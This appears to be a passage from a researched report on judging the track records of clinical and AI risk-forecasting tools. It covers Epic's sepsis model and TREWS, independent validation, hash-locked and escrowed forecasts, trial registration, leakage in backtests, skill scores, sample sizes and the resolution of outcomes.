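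One scoring rule in the four-system test came from Epic. The company advises against relying on scores from the first hour when there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% at the other three systems. The rule is reasonable because the model doesn't work without the data, but a hospital that reads only the AUC would not realise that the tool gives no usable warning for up to 30% of its sepsis patients.

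The testers did not work for Epic, but their employers were Epic's customers. Only customers can run such a test, so its independence is a matter of degree. MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the new version scored best, was in the top tier of Epic's honor roll in 2026. That is no reason to doubt its data, and Michigan was also a customer when its researchers published the most damaging result.

Publishing a bad result also did not end the use of the tool. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

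### How often outsiders check

The Epic model was unusual in getting so much attention. Most clinical prediction tools never have an independent validation at all.

Siontis and colleagues, in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), found external validations for 32 of 127 newly published models. For 22 of the 127 (17%), the validators were entirely separate from the developers. Ban, Stevens and Perera, in *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules* (2018), applied a stricter test of independence to models that predict heart disease and stroke. They excluded validators who had ever written a paper with the developers or had any other visible conflict of interest, and found independent validations for 29 of 125 models. They estimated that a new model had about a 10% chance of an independent validation within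 five years and 24% within ten.

When a validation does exist, the developers have often done it themselves. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) examined 78 articles from 2010 that tested a model on new data. Of these, 33 also introduced the model they tested. The other 45 only tested existing models, but 18 of them shared at least one author with the paper that introduced the model. Developers were therefore involved in 51 of the 78 articles.

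The record looks worse in orthopaedic surgery. In *Availability and reporting quality of external validations of machine-learning prediction models*, Groot, Bindels and colleagues (2021) found external validations for only 10 of 59 models that predict how patients fare after an operation. Of the 18 validation studies, 17 shared an author with the original model. Nine of the 18 appeared in the same paper that introduced the model, which makes the overlap automatic, but eight of the other nine also shared an author. All 18 reported that the model still ranked patients well. Groot and colleagues nevertheless rated 17 of them at high risk of bias, mainly because the samples were small or the authors had not checked calibration.

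That review has a similar problem. Two of its authors, Michiel Bongers and Aditya Karhade, were lead authors of four of the 18 validations it assessed. They were still critical of their own field, and in a small speciality, as in AI forecasting today, the people who know the models best are usually the people who built them.

Collins and colleagues found in their 2014 review that models had an average AUC of 0.78 when their developers tested them and 0.72 when outsiders did. (The review reports the c-index, which equals the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes.) The two groups of studies tested different models on different patients, so this gap doesn't by itself establish bias, though it is the figure that looks most like evidence of it. Developers often tested on patients who resembled the original ones, and 12 of the 33 papers that both developed and tested a model used later patients from the same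 hospital. Of the 45 studies that only tested existing models, 17 deliberately changed the definition of the outcome, and a model usually does worse at predicting an outcome it was not built for.

Siontis and colleagues made a better comparison, because they measured how far each model fell from its own original AUC. The typical fall was 0.04 when the validators included a developer and 0.05 when they did not. If developers routinely manipulated their validations, the fall should be much larger when they were not involved. Most of the fall seems to come from moving to new patients, whoever runs the test. Bias is still possible, because a review cannot include unfavourable validations that developers left unpublished. On new data, 19 models lost at least 0.03 and none gained that much. It is therefore safest to assume that any seller's first published figure is somewhat too high, even if the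 seller is honest.

In Ban and colleagues' data, only one of the 19 cardiovascular models whose developers had included an external validation in the original paper later received an independent one, compared with 28 of the other 106 models. This ought to worry buyers, although the difference could be chance. Developers may also have started including such tests only recently, which would leave outsiders less time to follow up. Or a respectable-looking test by the developer may make outsiders feel that the work has been done.

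Counting shared authors misses some conflicts, because a company can pay someone who had no part in building its product. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) examines industry payments connected with AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. A buyer who wants to know whether a validation is independent should look up the validators' funding as well as their names.

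### FRAX and the unpublished formula

Outsiders sometimes cannot properly test a prediction tool. FRAX, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of breaking a bone because of osteoporosis, appears in numerous clinical guidelines, but its developers released it as an online tool without publishing its equations. In their 2014 review, Collins and colleagues give it as their example of a model so poorly reported that independent evaluation is impossible.

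Testing a fracture-risk calculator without access to its formula is difficult but not strictly impossible. A researcher could enter patients into the website one by one, record the percentages and follow the patients to see who breaks a bone. But a good test needs thousands of patients, and entering them by hand would be slow and introduce many copying errors. If the percentages proved wrong, the researcher could not tell which part of the formula was at fault. The owner could also change the formula during the study without anyone noticing.

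When an equation is kept secret, only insiders and people they choose to help can test it. The 2014 review includes six studies that tested existing nomograms, which are printed charts for working out a risk by hand. None was an independent test of a published equation on new patients. In three studies, the original paper had given only a link to a web calculator, not the underlying equation. In the other three, the testers included the original authors, who already had the equation.

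Outsiders seem more likely to validate a model when its developers publish it in full. Among the cardiovascular models that Ban and colleagues studied, outsiders validated 24 of the 78 (31%) whose developers had published everything needed to calculate a patient's risk, and 5 of the 47 (11%) whose developers had not. A few well-documented American models are famous, which probably explains some of the difference. Openness alone is also not enough, since outsiders validated almost none of the orthopaedic models, though all were free to use online.

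The Epic model shows that a prediction tool can sometimes be tested without its formula. Epic says that its customers' administrators can see the full formula, though the public cannot. The Michigan studies were possible because the hospital had a stored score for every patient every 15 minutes and knew how each patient had fared. A company that sells AI risk forecasts could keep its method private and still be tested in the same way if it let outsiders submit their own questions in bulk and keep the dated answers. If it offers only a display of past successes, its forecasts are harder to check than those of FRAX.

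### TREWS, a founder's favourable result

Not every self-evaluated tool disappoints. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a rival sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University. Suchi Saria, who led its development, directs an AI and health laboratory at Hopkins and founded Bayesian Health, a university spinoff, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*. The company sells a platform that uses a hospital's records to predict sepsis and other dangers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Johns Hopkins spinoff launches clinical risk prediction platform*.

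Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with the system, reports that it caught 82% of sepsis cases and that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Both figures are far better than those of the first Epic model, which caught 33% of cases and was right in 12% of its alerts. But clinicians confirmed the TREWS alerts just after the system had told them the patient might have sepsis. The version in use at one hospital also waited for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which makes an alert more likely to be right but less likely to be early.

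The more important claim is that TREWS saves lives. Roy Adams, Saria and colleagues published the evidence in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. Among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, as Medical Xpress (2022) reported.

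The study was prospective, which rules out hindsight, but its two groups may still have differed. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients with the most obvious and treatable infections, or on days when the ward was well staffed. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. All the patients had also been flagged, so the study compares fast responses to alerts with slow ones, rather than hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that lack it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is more than an observational study can support. The commentary is more careful about why TREWS did better than Epic's model, noting that the two differ in training data, definition of sepsis, institutional support and how closely clinicians were involved in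 the design.

Adams and colleagues disclosed that Saria and Johns Hopkins both hold shares in Bayesian Health, and that both, along with another author, are entitled to income from the company's licence. Johns Hopkins reviewed this arrangement and approved it under its conflict-of-interest policies. That is more than most sellers of forecasts do, since someone other than the founder examined the founder's stake. But Johns Hopkins itself stood to gain from the product and was the research team's home institution. The disclosure does not mention any conditions, such as keeping shareholders away from the data analysis, so readers cannot tell what the review changed.

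No outside team seems to have published a replication of the mortality result. The nearest attempt involved the TREWScore, an older relative of TREWS that predicts septic shock in intensive care. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems a Dutch group had when it tried to bring the score to a hospital in Utrecht. The patients were different, and the outcome definition and some of the required measurements did not transfer neatly. These problems are not direct evidence against TREWS, but they show why a good result at Hopkins may not hold at other hospitals.

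Wong, Currey and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally scores lower than the figures reported for TREWS and two other advanced systems. The Epic figures in that comparison come from outsiders, while the TREWS figures come from a team that includes the system's founder. A fairer comparison would run both tools silently on the same patients, at a hospital with no shares in either company. To find out whether TREWS saves lives, hospitals would also have to switch it on in randomly chosen wards and leave it off in others.

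## Fixing the forecasts before the outcomes are known

A dated email can prove that a company predicted a flood before it happened, but it doesn't show how many other floods the company predicted that never came. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine a group whose model gave the starting dates of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests heavily in the forecasts and prepares for the next predicted flood, which doesn't happen. The model had predicted ten large floods, and only three of them occurred.

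The example comes from a draft standard for AI weather forecasts for farmers in low- and middle-income countries. Cheap AI models now let start-ups and small research groups produce these forecasts, and the governments and funders who pay for them often can't tell good ones from bad. These are AI risk forecasts in the first sense, but most of the draft would also suit sellers of other forecasts.

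A record that readers can rely on takes four steps, in this order:

1. State the questions, the resolution rule and the scoring rule.
2. Issue the forecasts.
3. Lock them, so that nobody can change them.
4. Publish every one, including the failures.

A seller who follows this order has few choices left to make once the outcomes are in.

### Questions, resolution and scoring

The list of questions determines which forecasts are scored. Aitken and colleagues want forecasters to run their models on a regular schedule, such as every week of the season, and to score every forecast. Scoring only the forecasts from the week before a known flood would hide false alarms, much as scoring Epic's sepsis model once per hospital stay hid many of its false alarms. If a system sends warnings only under certain conditions, the seller should state those conditions in advance and score every case that meets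 them.

A resolution rule says what counts as the event and who decides. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about an AI risk in the second sense from ForecastBench, a widely used test of forecasters. The question is whether an infrastructure disaster that costs over $1 billion in a G20 country and is "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" will occur before 2025. The cost, place and deadline are clear, but "widely attributed" is not. If a government blamed an AI system and the power company blamed a contractor, a forecaster who had said 2% and one who had said 60% could both claim success. Naming one agency's report as decisive would prevent that. A developer that gives only a rating, such as Anthropic's "low", has no precise forecast to lock.

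Vague forecasts cause a similar problem because more outcomes can match them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave language models recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over the next few months. Working from a summary of the papers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got at least one idea right in 95% of tests, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. But when Li and colleagues assessed the ideas without looking at the outcomes, they found that Qwen2.5's were broader. They could not say how much of its advantage came from that breadth.

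The scoring rule also needs to be set in advance, since Ramdowar got two very different accuracy figures from the same forecasts. If a definition proves unworkable and has to change, Aitken and colleagues ask the forecaster to announce the change and report every result under both the old and new definitions.

### Four ways to lock a forecast

The simplest way to prevent later changes to a forecast is to publish it openly when it is issued. A post on the seller's own website offers weak protection, because the seller can edit or delete it. Aitken and colleagues suggest depositing each forecast in real time, not at the end of the season, in an outside archive such as Zenodo, a public repository for research.

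Companies may object to publishing forecasts in real time, because customers have little reason to pay for a forecast that anyone can read, and a firm that bets on its forecasts will want to trade first. Aitken and colleagues suggest that such firms can instead put their forecasts in escrow, where an independent third party holds them for later checking, or publish an encrypted or hashed version.

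A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives that string. A seller can therefore publish the string today and the forecast next month, and anyone can run the formula on the forecast to check that it gives the published string.

A hash of the forecast alone is easy to crack when there are few possible forecasts. If the text is "Flood in May: 30%", a rival who guesses the wording can instantly hash it with each of the 101 whole percentages and see which hash matches. The seller prevents this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the text before hashing it. At the reveal, the seller publishes the salt with the forecast so that others can recompute the hash.

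| Lock | What outsiders see before the outcome | Whom they must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The forecast | Whoever runs the site | The seller may control the site |
| Third-party archive | The forecast and the archive's date | The archive | The seller gives the product away |
| Escrow | At most, that a deposit exists | The escrow holder | The holder may depend on the seller's fees |
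| Hash commitment | A string of characters | Whoever dates the string | The seller may never reveal the failures |

Foresight Arena, a contest for AI forecasters, requires hash commitments (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions taken from the betting exchange Polymarket. Before a deadline, each AI agent hashes the round number, its probabilities and a 32-byte salt, and submits the hash to a public blockchain, a shared record whose past entries nobody can practically alter. After the deadline, the agent reveals its probabilities and salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. The system that settles Polymarket's own bets supplies the outcomes, so competitors have no say in how the questions are resolved.

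The paper also contains a leaderboard with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place. The scores come from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders, so they are not evidence about that model. Live results are still to come. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say this plainly beside the results, but they write in the introduction that all the paper's numbers come from the blockchain.

### Revealing only the winners

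None of these methods limits how many forecasts a seller makes. In *An interesting scam involving timestamps*, Austin-Williams describes an imaginary company that claims to know each day whether the shares of 30 large firms will rise or fall. Every evening for 30 days, it publishes a document with all 30 calls correct, and a cryptographic timestamp proves that the document existed the day before. The timestamps are genuine, but each day the company writes a document for every possible combination of rises and falls, 1,073,741,824 in all, and timestamps them together with a single hash. The next evening it publishes only the correct one.

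A seller can look skilful by luck. Someone who makes 20 yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, since 60,460 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong forecasts have at least that many correct. A buyer who sees 14 out of 20 might reasonably suspect some skill.

Now suppose the seller locks ten separate series under ten names. Each has a 94.2% chance of getting fewer than 14 right, so the chance that all ten do is 0.942^10, or 55%. The chance that at least one series gets 14 or more right is therefore about 45%, and with 50 series it is 95%. The seller can advertise the best one, and every forecast in it will pass any check of its date.

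Buyers can rule out hidden forecasts only if they have the complete forecast ledger and know how many forecasts it should contain. A seller can fix the total by announcing the questions, dates and account name before the first forecast, and by numbering the entries. Readers can then treat any forecast the seller doesn't reveal as a failure, for example by giving it a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

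*Sealed Predictions* describes a free website for locking predictions, built by a pseudonymous developer, George. The site has two other useful rules. Each prediction unseals automatically on a date its author chose at the start, and nobody can delete a prediction. George banned deletion to stop users from making many similar claims and keeping only the accurate ones. Users still have to trust George, who holds the keys and could read sealed predictions early.

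But a known total covers only the accounts the buyer knows about. Foresight Arena gives every agent the same questions and allows one entry per round, yet anyone with a blockchain address can join for free. A firm could enter ten agents and advertise only the one that scored best. The seller therefore has to declare all its accounts, and an outsider with access to its records has to confirm that there are no others.

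### Trial registration in medicine

Medicine has the same problem with clinical trials. A heart trial can measure deaths, strokes, heart attacks, blood pressure and the narrowing of arteries, and researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results are in effect picking the best of several results. To prevent this, researchers list the trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication in its members' journals.

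*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

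The other results of the registered trials suggest why. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, not far from the share before 2000.

This before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall. Only the later trials had registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They also counted a trial as registered if it registered at any time before publication. In their list, 18 of the 25 trials began before 2000, when they say the new rules took effect,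 so many probably registered when they were already under way, which is a weaker safeguard than registering before the trial starts.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, made a better-controlled comparison, between trials of similar treatments for the same condition. Trials that had not been registered at the start tended to show larger benefits. If the trials registered at the start found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the others would typically find a cut of about 35%. But the 95% interval just includes no difference, so registration may have less effect than Kaplan and Irvin's figures suggest.

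Many researchers also ignored the rule. Dechartres and colleagues found that only 52% of trials known to have begun after it took effect were registered on time. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review covering more than 8,000 trials, suggests that one reason is that some editors fear losing submissions if they reject unregistered trials. Buyers of forecasts will likewise be tempted to accept an attractive product that has no ledger.

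Clinical prediction tools are the closest medical counterpart to AI risk forecasts. Researchers do not have to register studies of these tools, although registration could reduce selective reporting and inflated claims, according to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*. Registries accept such studies, but researchers disagree about whether registration should be compulsory, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, found no protocols or registrations available. A forecasting company that locked and published all its forecasts would be doing more than most developers of clinical prediction tools.

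### Why a backtest cannot replace the lock

A seller can run a backtest without waiting for outcomes, but for AI forecasters the result can be badly wrong if information about the outcomes leaks through search results or training data.

Leaks through search can account for nearly all of a system's apparent skill. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* tested a language model on 93 questions for which Google's date filter had let through at least one page that gave away the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.24 when it saw only pages without leaks, barely better than saying 50% every time, and 0.11 when it saw the pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The experiment deliberately used badly affected questions, so the average effect would be smaller.

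These leaks are hard to block because web pages change. For a 2021 question about North Korean missiles, the filter returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Search rankings can leak too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" that was limited to dates before the Covid-19 pandemic but still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. The system described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: a date filter, a language model that checks the results for later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions.

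A model can also remember an outcome from its training data, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint memory helps a lot. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

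Auditors usually look for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. This check can give false alarms, because models have more information about the months near their cutoff and so forecast them better even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of the check using only questions resolved after the cutoff, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised, and four of five leading models still looked contaminated. With better tests, such as looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious. They conclude that backtests are still usable with a sound reference for comparison.

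Even a backtest free of leaks doesn't fix the forecasts before the outcomes are known. A developer can try ten versions of a system on the same past questions and report only the best, which may have scored highest by chance. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a group that trains a rain model on data up to 2020 and tests it on data from 2021 to 2025, but uses the test results to choose the model's features. The forecasts then do much worse in real use than in the test. If AI agents build the model, the human developers may not even know whether the agents used the test data.

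### The AIA Forecaster

Bridgewater, an investment firm, put unusual effort into checking the backtests of its AIA Forecaster. In this system, several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, another investigates their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the result. On ForecastBench the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

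To look for leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model judge the search results, then checked 502 of its judgments by hand. Of the 81 results it had flagged, only 16 were real leaks, and it had missed 9 leaks among the 421 it passed as clean. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leak, but the model missed leaks in 2% of the results it passed as clean, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecasts on heavily flagged questions with 50% raised it to 0.1166. The effect of leaks on this system looks small, though neither test corrects for those the model missed.

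The effect was large when the system used a different language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The system scored 0.108 on a harder set of questions from a prediction market, better than the market's 0.111. Alur and colleagues then found that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and they call the result "a mirage". A seller that skipped the audit could have advertised the system as beating the market.

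The AIA Forecaster was also tested on events that had not yet happened. On each of seven nights in August 2025, it forecast 250 questions from open prediction markets without access to the prices. By 26 August, 64 markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. In the backtest on market questions, the system had done worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111, so the live test gives no sign that leaks had inflated its backtest results.

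The 64 questions are not typical, because markets that close within 11 days often concern imminent events. For the 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, Alur and colleagues could measure only how close the system came to the market price, not how accurate it was. They also mention no public archive or hash in describing the live test, so outsiders have to trust the reported timing. If Bridgewater had posted a salted hash of each night's forecasts and revealed them all a week later, anyone could have scored the remaining forecasts as the markets closed.

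## Scoring the record

A seller can lock and publish every forecast and still choose a flattering way to score them. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) tested several simple forecasting systems on 1,077 questions from ForecastBench. One system had a Brier score of 0.185 on the whole set. It scored 0.017 on the 70 questions from Polymarket and 0.249 on 192 questions about share prices, where always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Dropping the questions from three databases of share prices and other statistics would have improved its overall score to 0.124 without changing any forecast. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same questions.

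The date of scoring matters too. A forecast that a harm will happen within a year can come true at any time, but nobody can call it false until the year is over. After six months, the only settled questions will be those where the harm occurred, so scoring only those overstates how often harms happen. Counting the open questions as harms avoided understates it. The simplest rule is to wait until every forecast in a batch has reached its deadline and then score the whole batch. Sellers that update their forecasts daily also need to say which update counts, because an outcome is usually easier to forecast just before it is known.

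### Skill scores and baselines

A skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline on the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Comparing forecasts with a baseline is essential when events are rare. Suppose two sellers forecast whether each of 1,000 hospitals will suffer a serious cyberattack within a year, and 20 hospitals do. Seller A gives every hospital a 5% chance. Seller B gives a 20% chance to 50 hospitals, ten of which suffer an attack, and a 1% chance to the other 950. The baseline gives every hospital a 2% chance.

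| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Seller A | 0.0205 | −0.05 |
| Seller B | 0.0179 | 0.09 |

Seller A could truthfully advertise a Brier score about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.111 on ForecastBench, but it has no skill because it can't tell one hospital from another and overstates the risk. Seller B found half of the attacks in a twentieth of the hospitals, which would be very useful to an insurer, but its Brier score is almost the same as Seller A's.

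Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a classical formula that explains why. The Brier score equals uncertainty, plus miscalibration, minus separation. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for both sellers. Miscalibration is the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, and adds 0.0009 to Seller A's score. Separation measures how well the forecaster distinguishes risky cases from safe ones, and subtracts 0.0017 from Seller B's score. When events are rare, uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot influence, is much larger than the two terms that show ability. The percentage of correct forecasts is an even worse measure, because a seller who always says "no attack" is right 98% of the time.

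A seller can also improve its skill score by choosing a weak baseline. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI models forecast 1,499 questions, of which 29% resolved yes. Their Brier scores give very different skill scores against a baseline of 50% and one of 29%:

| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against 29% |
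|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The weaker baseline more than doubles the apparent skill of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody knew the 29% figure in advance, but a forecaster could have estimated it closely. Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, resolve yes.

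A harder baseline to beat is how often the event happened in the past. For a question such as whether unemployment will rise within three months, Wang counted how often it had risen over past periods of that length and moved the result slightly towards 50%. Across 16 sets of questions, this method had an average Brier score of 0.1841. Wang's best system, which chose among several methods for each question, scored 0.1839. This near-tie shows that a seller should have to beat the historical baseline before claiming skill. It doesn't show what the best AI forecasters can do, because all of the systems were simple programs that imitated AI agents.

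Where a betting market exists, its price is usually the baseline, since a buyer can read it for free. The price has to come from the same moment as the forecast. If a seller compares Friday's forecast with the previous Monday's price, the forecast gets credit for four days of news. Foresight Arena avoids this by recording the market price at the deadline for forecasts.

No single score can show whether forecasts go wrong in the range that matters to the buyer, so sellers often add a calibration plot, which compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. Many plots show only a few points, each an average over a group of forecasts. Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can hide bad forecasts by changing the number of groups, and recommend a smooth curve fitted to all the individual results.

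### How many events a test needs

Suppose a seller estimates a 2% chance for each of 200 independent harms, when the true chance is 4%. The forecasts imply four harms, but on average eight will happen. The count will vary, though, and about 9.5% of the time it will be four or fewer, which will make the seller look well calibrated or even too cautious.

If a seller forecasts a 2% chance of harm per event but the true rate is 4%, the forecasts imply one harm in 50 events, and there will be one or none about 40% of the time. About 13% of the time there will be none, and the seller can advertise a spotless record. Luck can also hurt an accurate seller. If the true rate is 2%, 200 events will still produce eight or more harms about 5% of the time.

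These figures assume that the harms are independent. If the 200 forecasts are about 200 companies that all use the same AI model, a single flaw could harm dozens of them at once, and the record would contain much less evidence than 200 independent forecasts would.

Clinical researchers used to rely on a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached these figures in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by testing six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. A seller of 2% forecasts would need 5,000 of them to meet the minimum and 10,000 to meet the ideal.

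Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that no fixed number of patients is right for validating every model. They simulated 100 small validations of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, in which the model's forecasts were exactly right by design. Even so, for patients with forecasts below 5%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30% across the validations.

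In their method, researchers choose how narrow the 95% interval around each measure should be, calculate how many patients each measure needs, and take the largest number. For the covid-19 model, 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC. But 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate, were needed to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether a model's high forecasts are too high and its low ones too low. Because deterioration was common, a rule of 100 events would have required only 233 patients.

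Rare outcomes require far more patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of a risk score for ovarian cancer surgery, uses the method to calculate how many patients are needed to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 10%. A complication that affects 20% of patients requires 1,538, and a death rate of 2% requires 18,839.

These figures use the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, which is √((1 − *f*)/(*N f*)) when a share *f* of *N* forecast events happens. For the seller with 200 forecasts and exactly the four harms it predicted, the standard error is about 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 2.6 times the predicted rate of 2%. This record therefore cannot rule out a true risk of 5%.

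The method is partly circular, because researchers have to assume how well the model performs before they can plan its test. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, replace the single assumed values with ranges and calculate the probability that a planned test will be precise enough. They also estimate how much a larger test would improve the decision about whether to use the model. In their covid-19 example, making that decision required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. Similarly, a buyer who only has to decide whether to act on a forecast may need a smaller record than one who uses it to set insurance premiums.

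A recent validation shows how long it takes to collect rare events. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, tested a Swedish tool on 19 years of records from a hospital in Oxford. Of 16,130 people who had come to the hospital after harming themselves, 106 died by suicide within a year. The tool still ranked patients fairly well, but the number of deaths was only 57% of what it had predicted. The researchers then adjusted the formula to fit the Oxford records, and predicted deaths matched observed deaths. This doesn't test the new formula, because the adjustment used the same deaths. Similarly, if a forecasting company recalibrates its system on past outcomes, its calibration on those outcomes is not a forecast record, because the outcomes were already known.

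Sellers who claim to beat a market need long records even when the events are common. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a seller needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01. They assume events with even odds and forecasts that typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster led the market by 0.011 in live use, over 64 questions. On the same assumptions, Bridgewater would have needed more than 1,100 questions to confirm that lead.

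### Who decides what happened

Bosse and colleagues, who work for FutureSearch, used AI agents to write, forecast and resolve their questions. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. A human forecaster then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. The agents had swapped yes and no on two questions, once in each direction, and had answered two others that they should have cancelled. The human took 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

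A 4% error rate in resolving questions is mostly harmless when the errors affect all forecasters alike. But if a forecaster gives 10% to an event that did not happen and the resolver wrongly records that it did, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Two such errors in 100 questions add 0.016 to the Brier score, about as much as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in this test. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score and also did most of the resolving. If it made the same error in interpreting a question when forecasting and when resolving, it would have marked its own mistake as correct. The human check is too small to show whether this happened.

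Small error rates matter more when harms are rare. If 20 harms occur in 1,000 cases and a resolver wrongly reports a harm in 1% of the other 980, the record will show about 30 harms, and an accurate seller will seem to have underestimated the risk by a third.

Medicine guards against biased resolution through blinding, where the people who decide whether a patient had the outcome do not see the prediction. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, asks whether researchers assessed outcomes "without use or knowledge of predictor data". The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such studies, asks researchers to describe any blinding and, if the outcome requires subjective interpretation, who judged it and how qualified they were.

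Blinding makes little difference when the outcome is death from any cause, but a lot when it is sepsis. A doctor who has just seen an alarm may order more tests and diagnose a borderline case that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Even the cause of a death can require judgment. Lagerberg and colleagues counted deaths of undetermined intent as suicides in their main analysis. When they counted only confirmed suicides, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 0.57 to 0.41.

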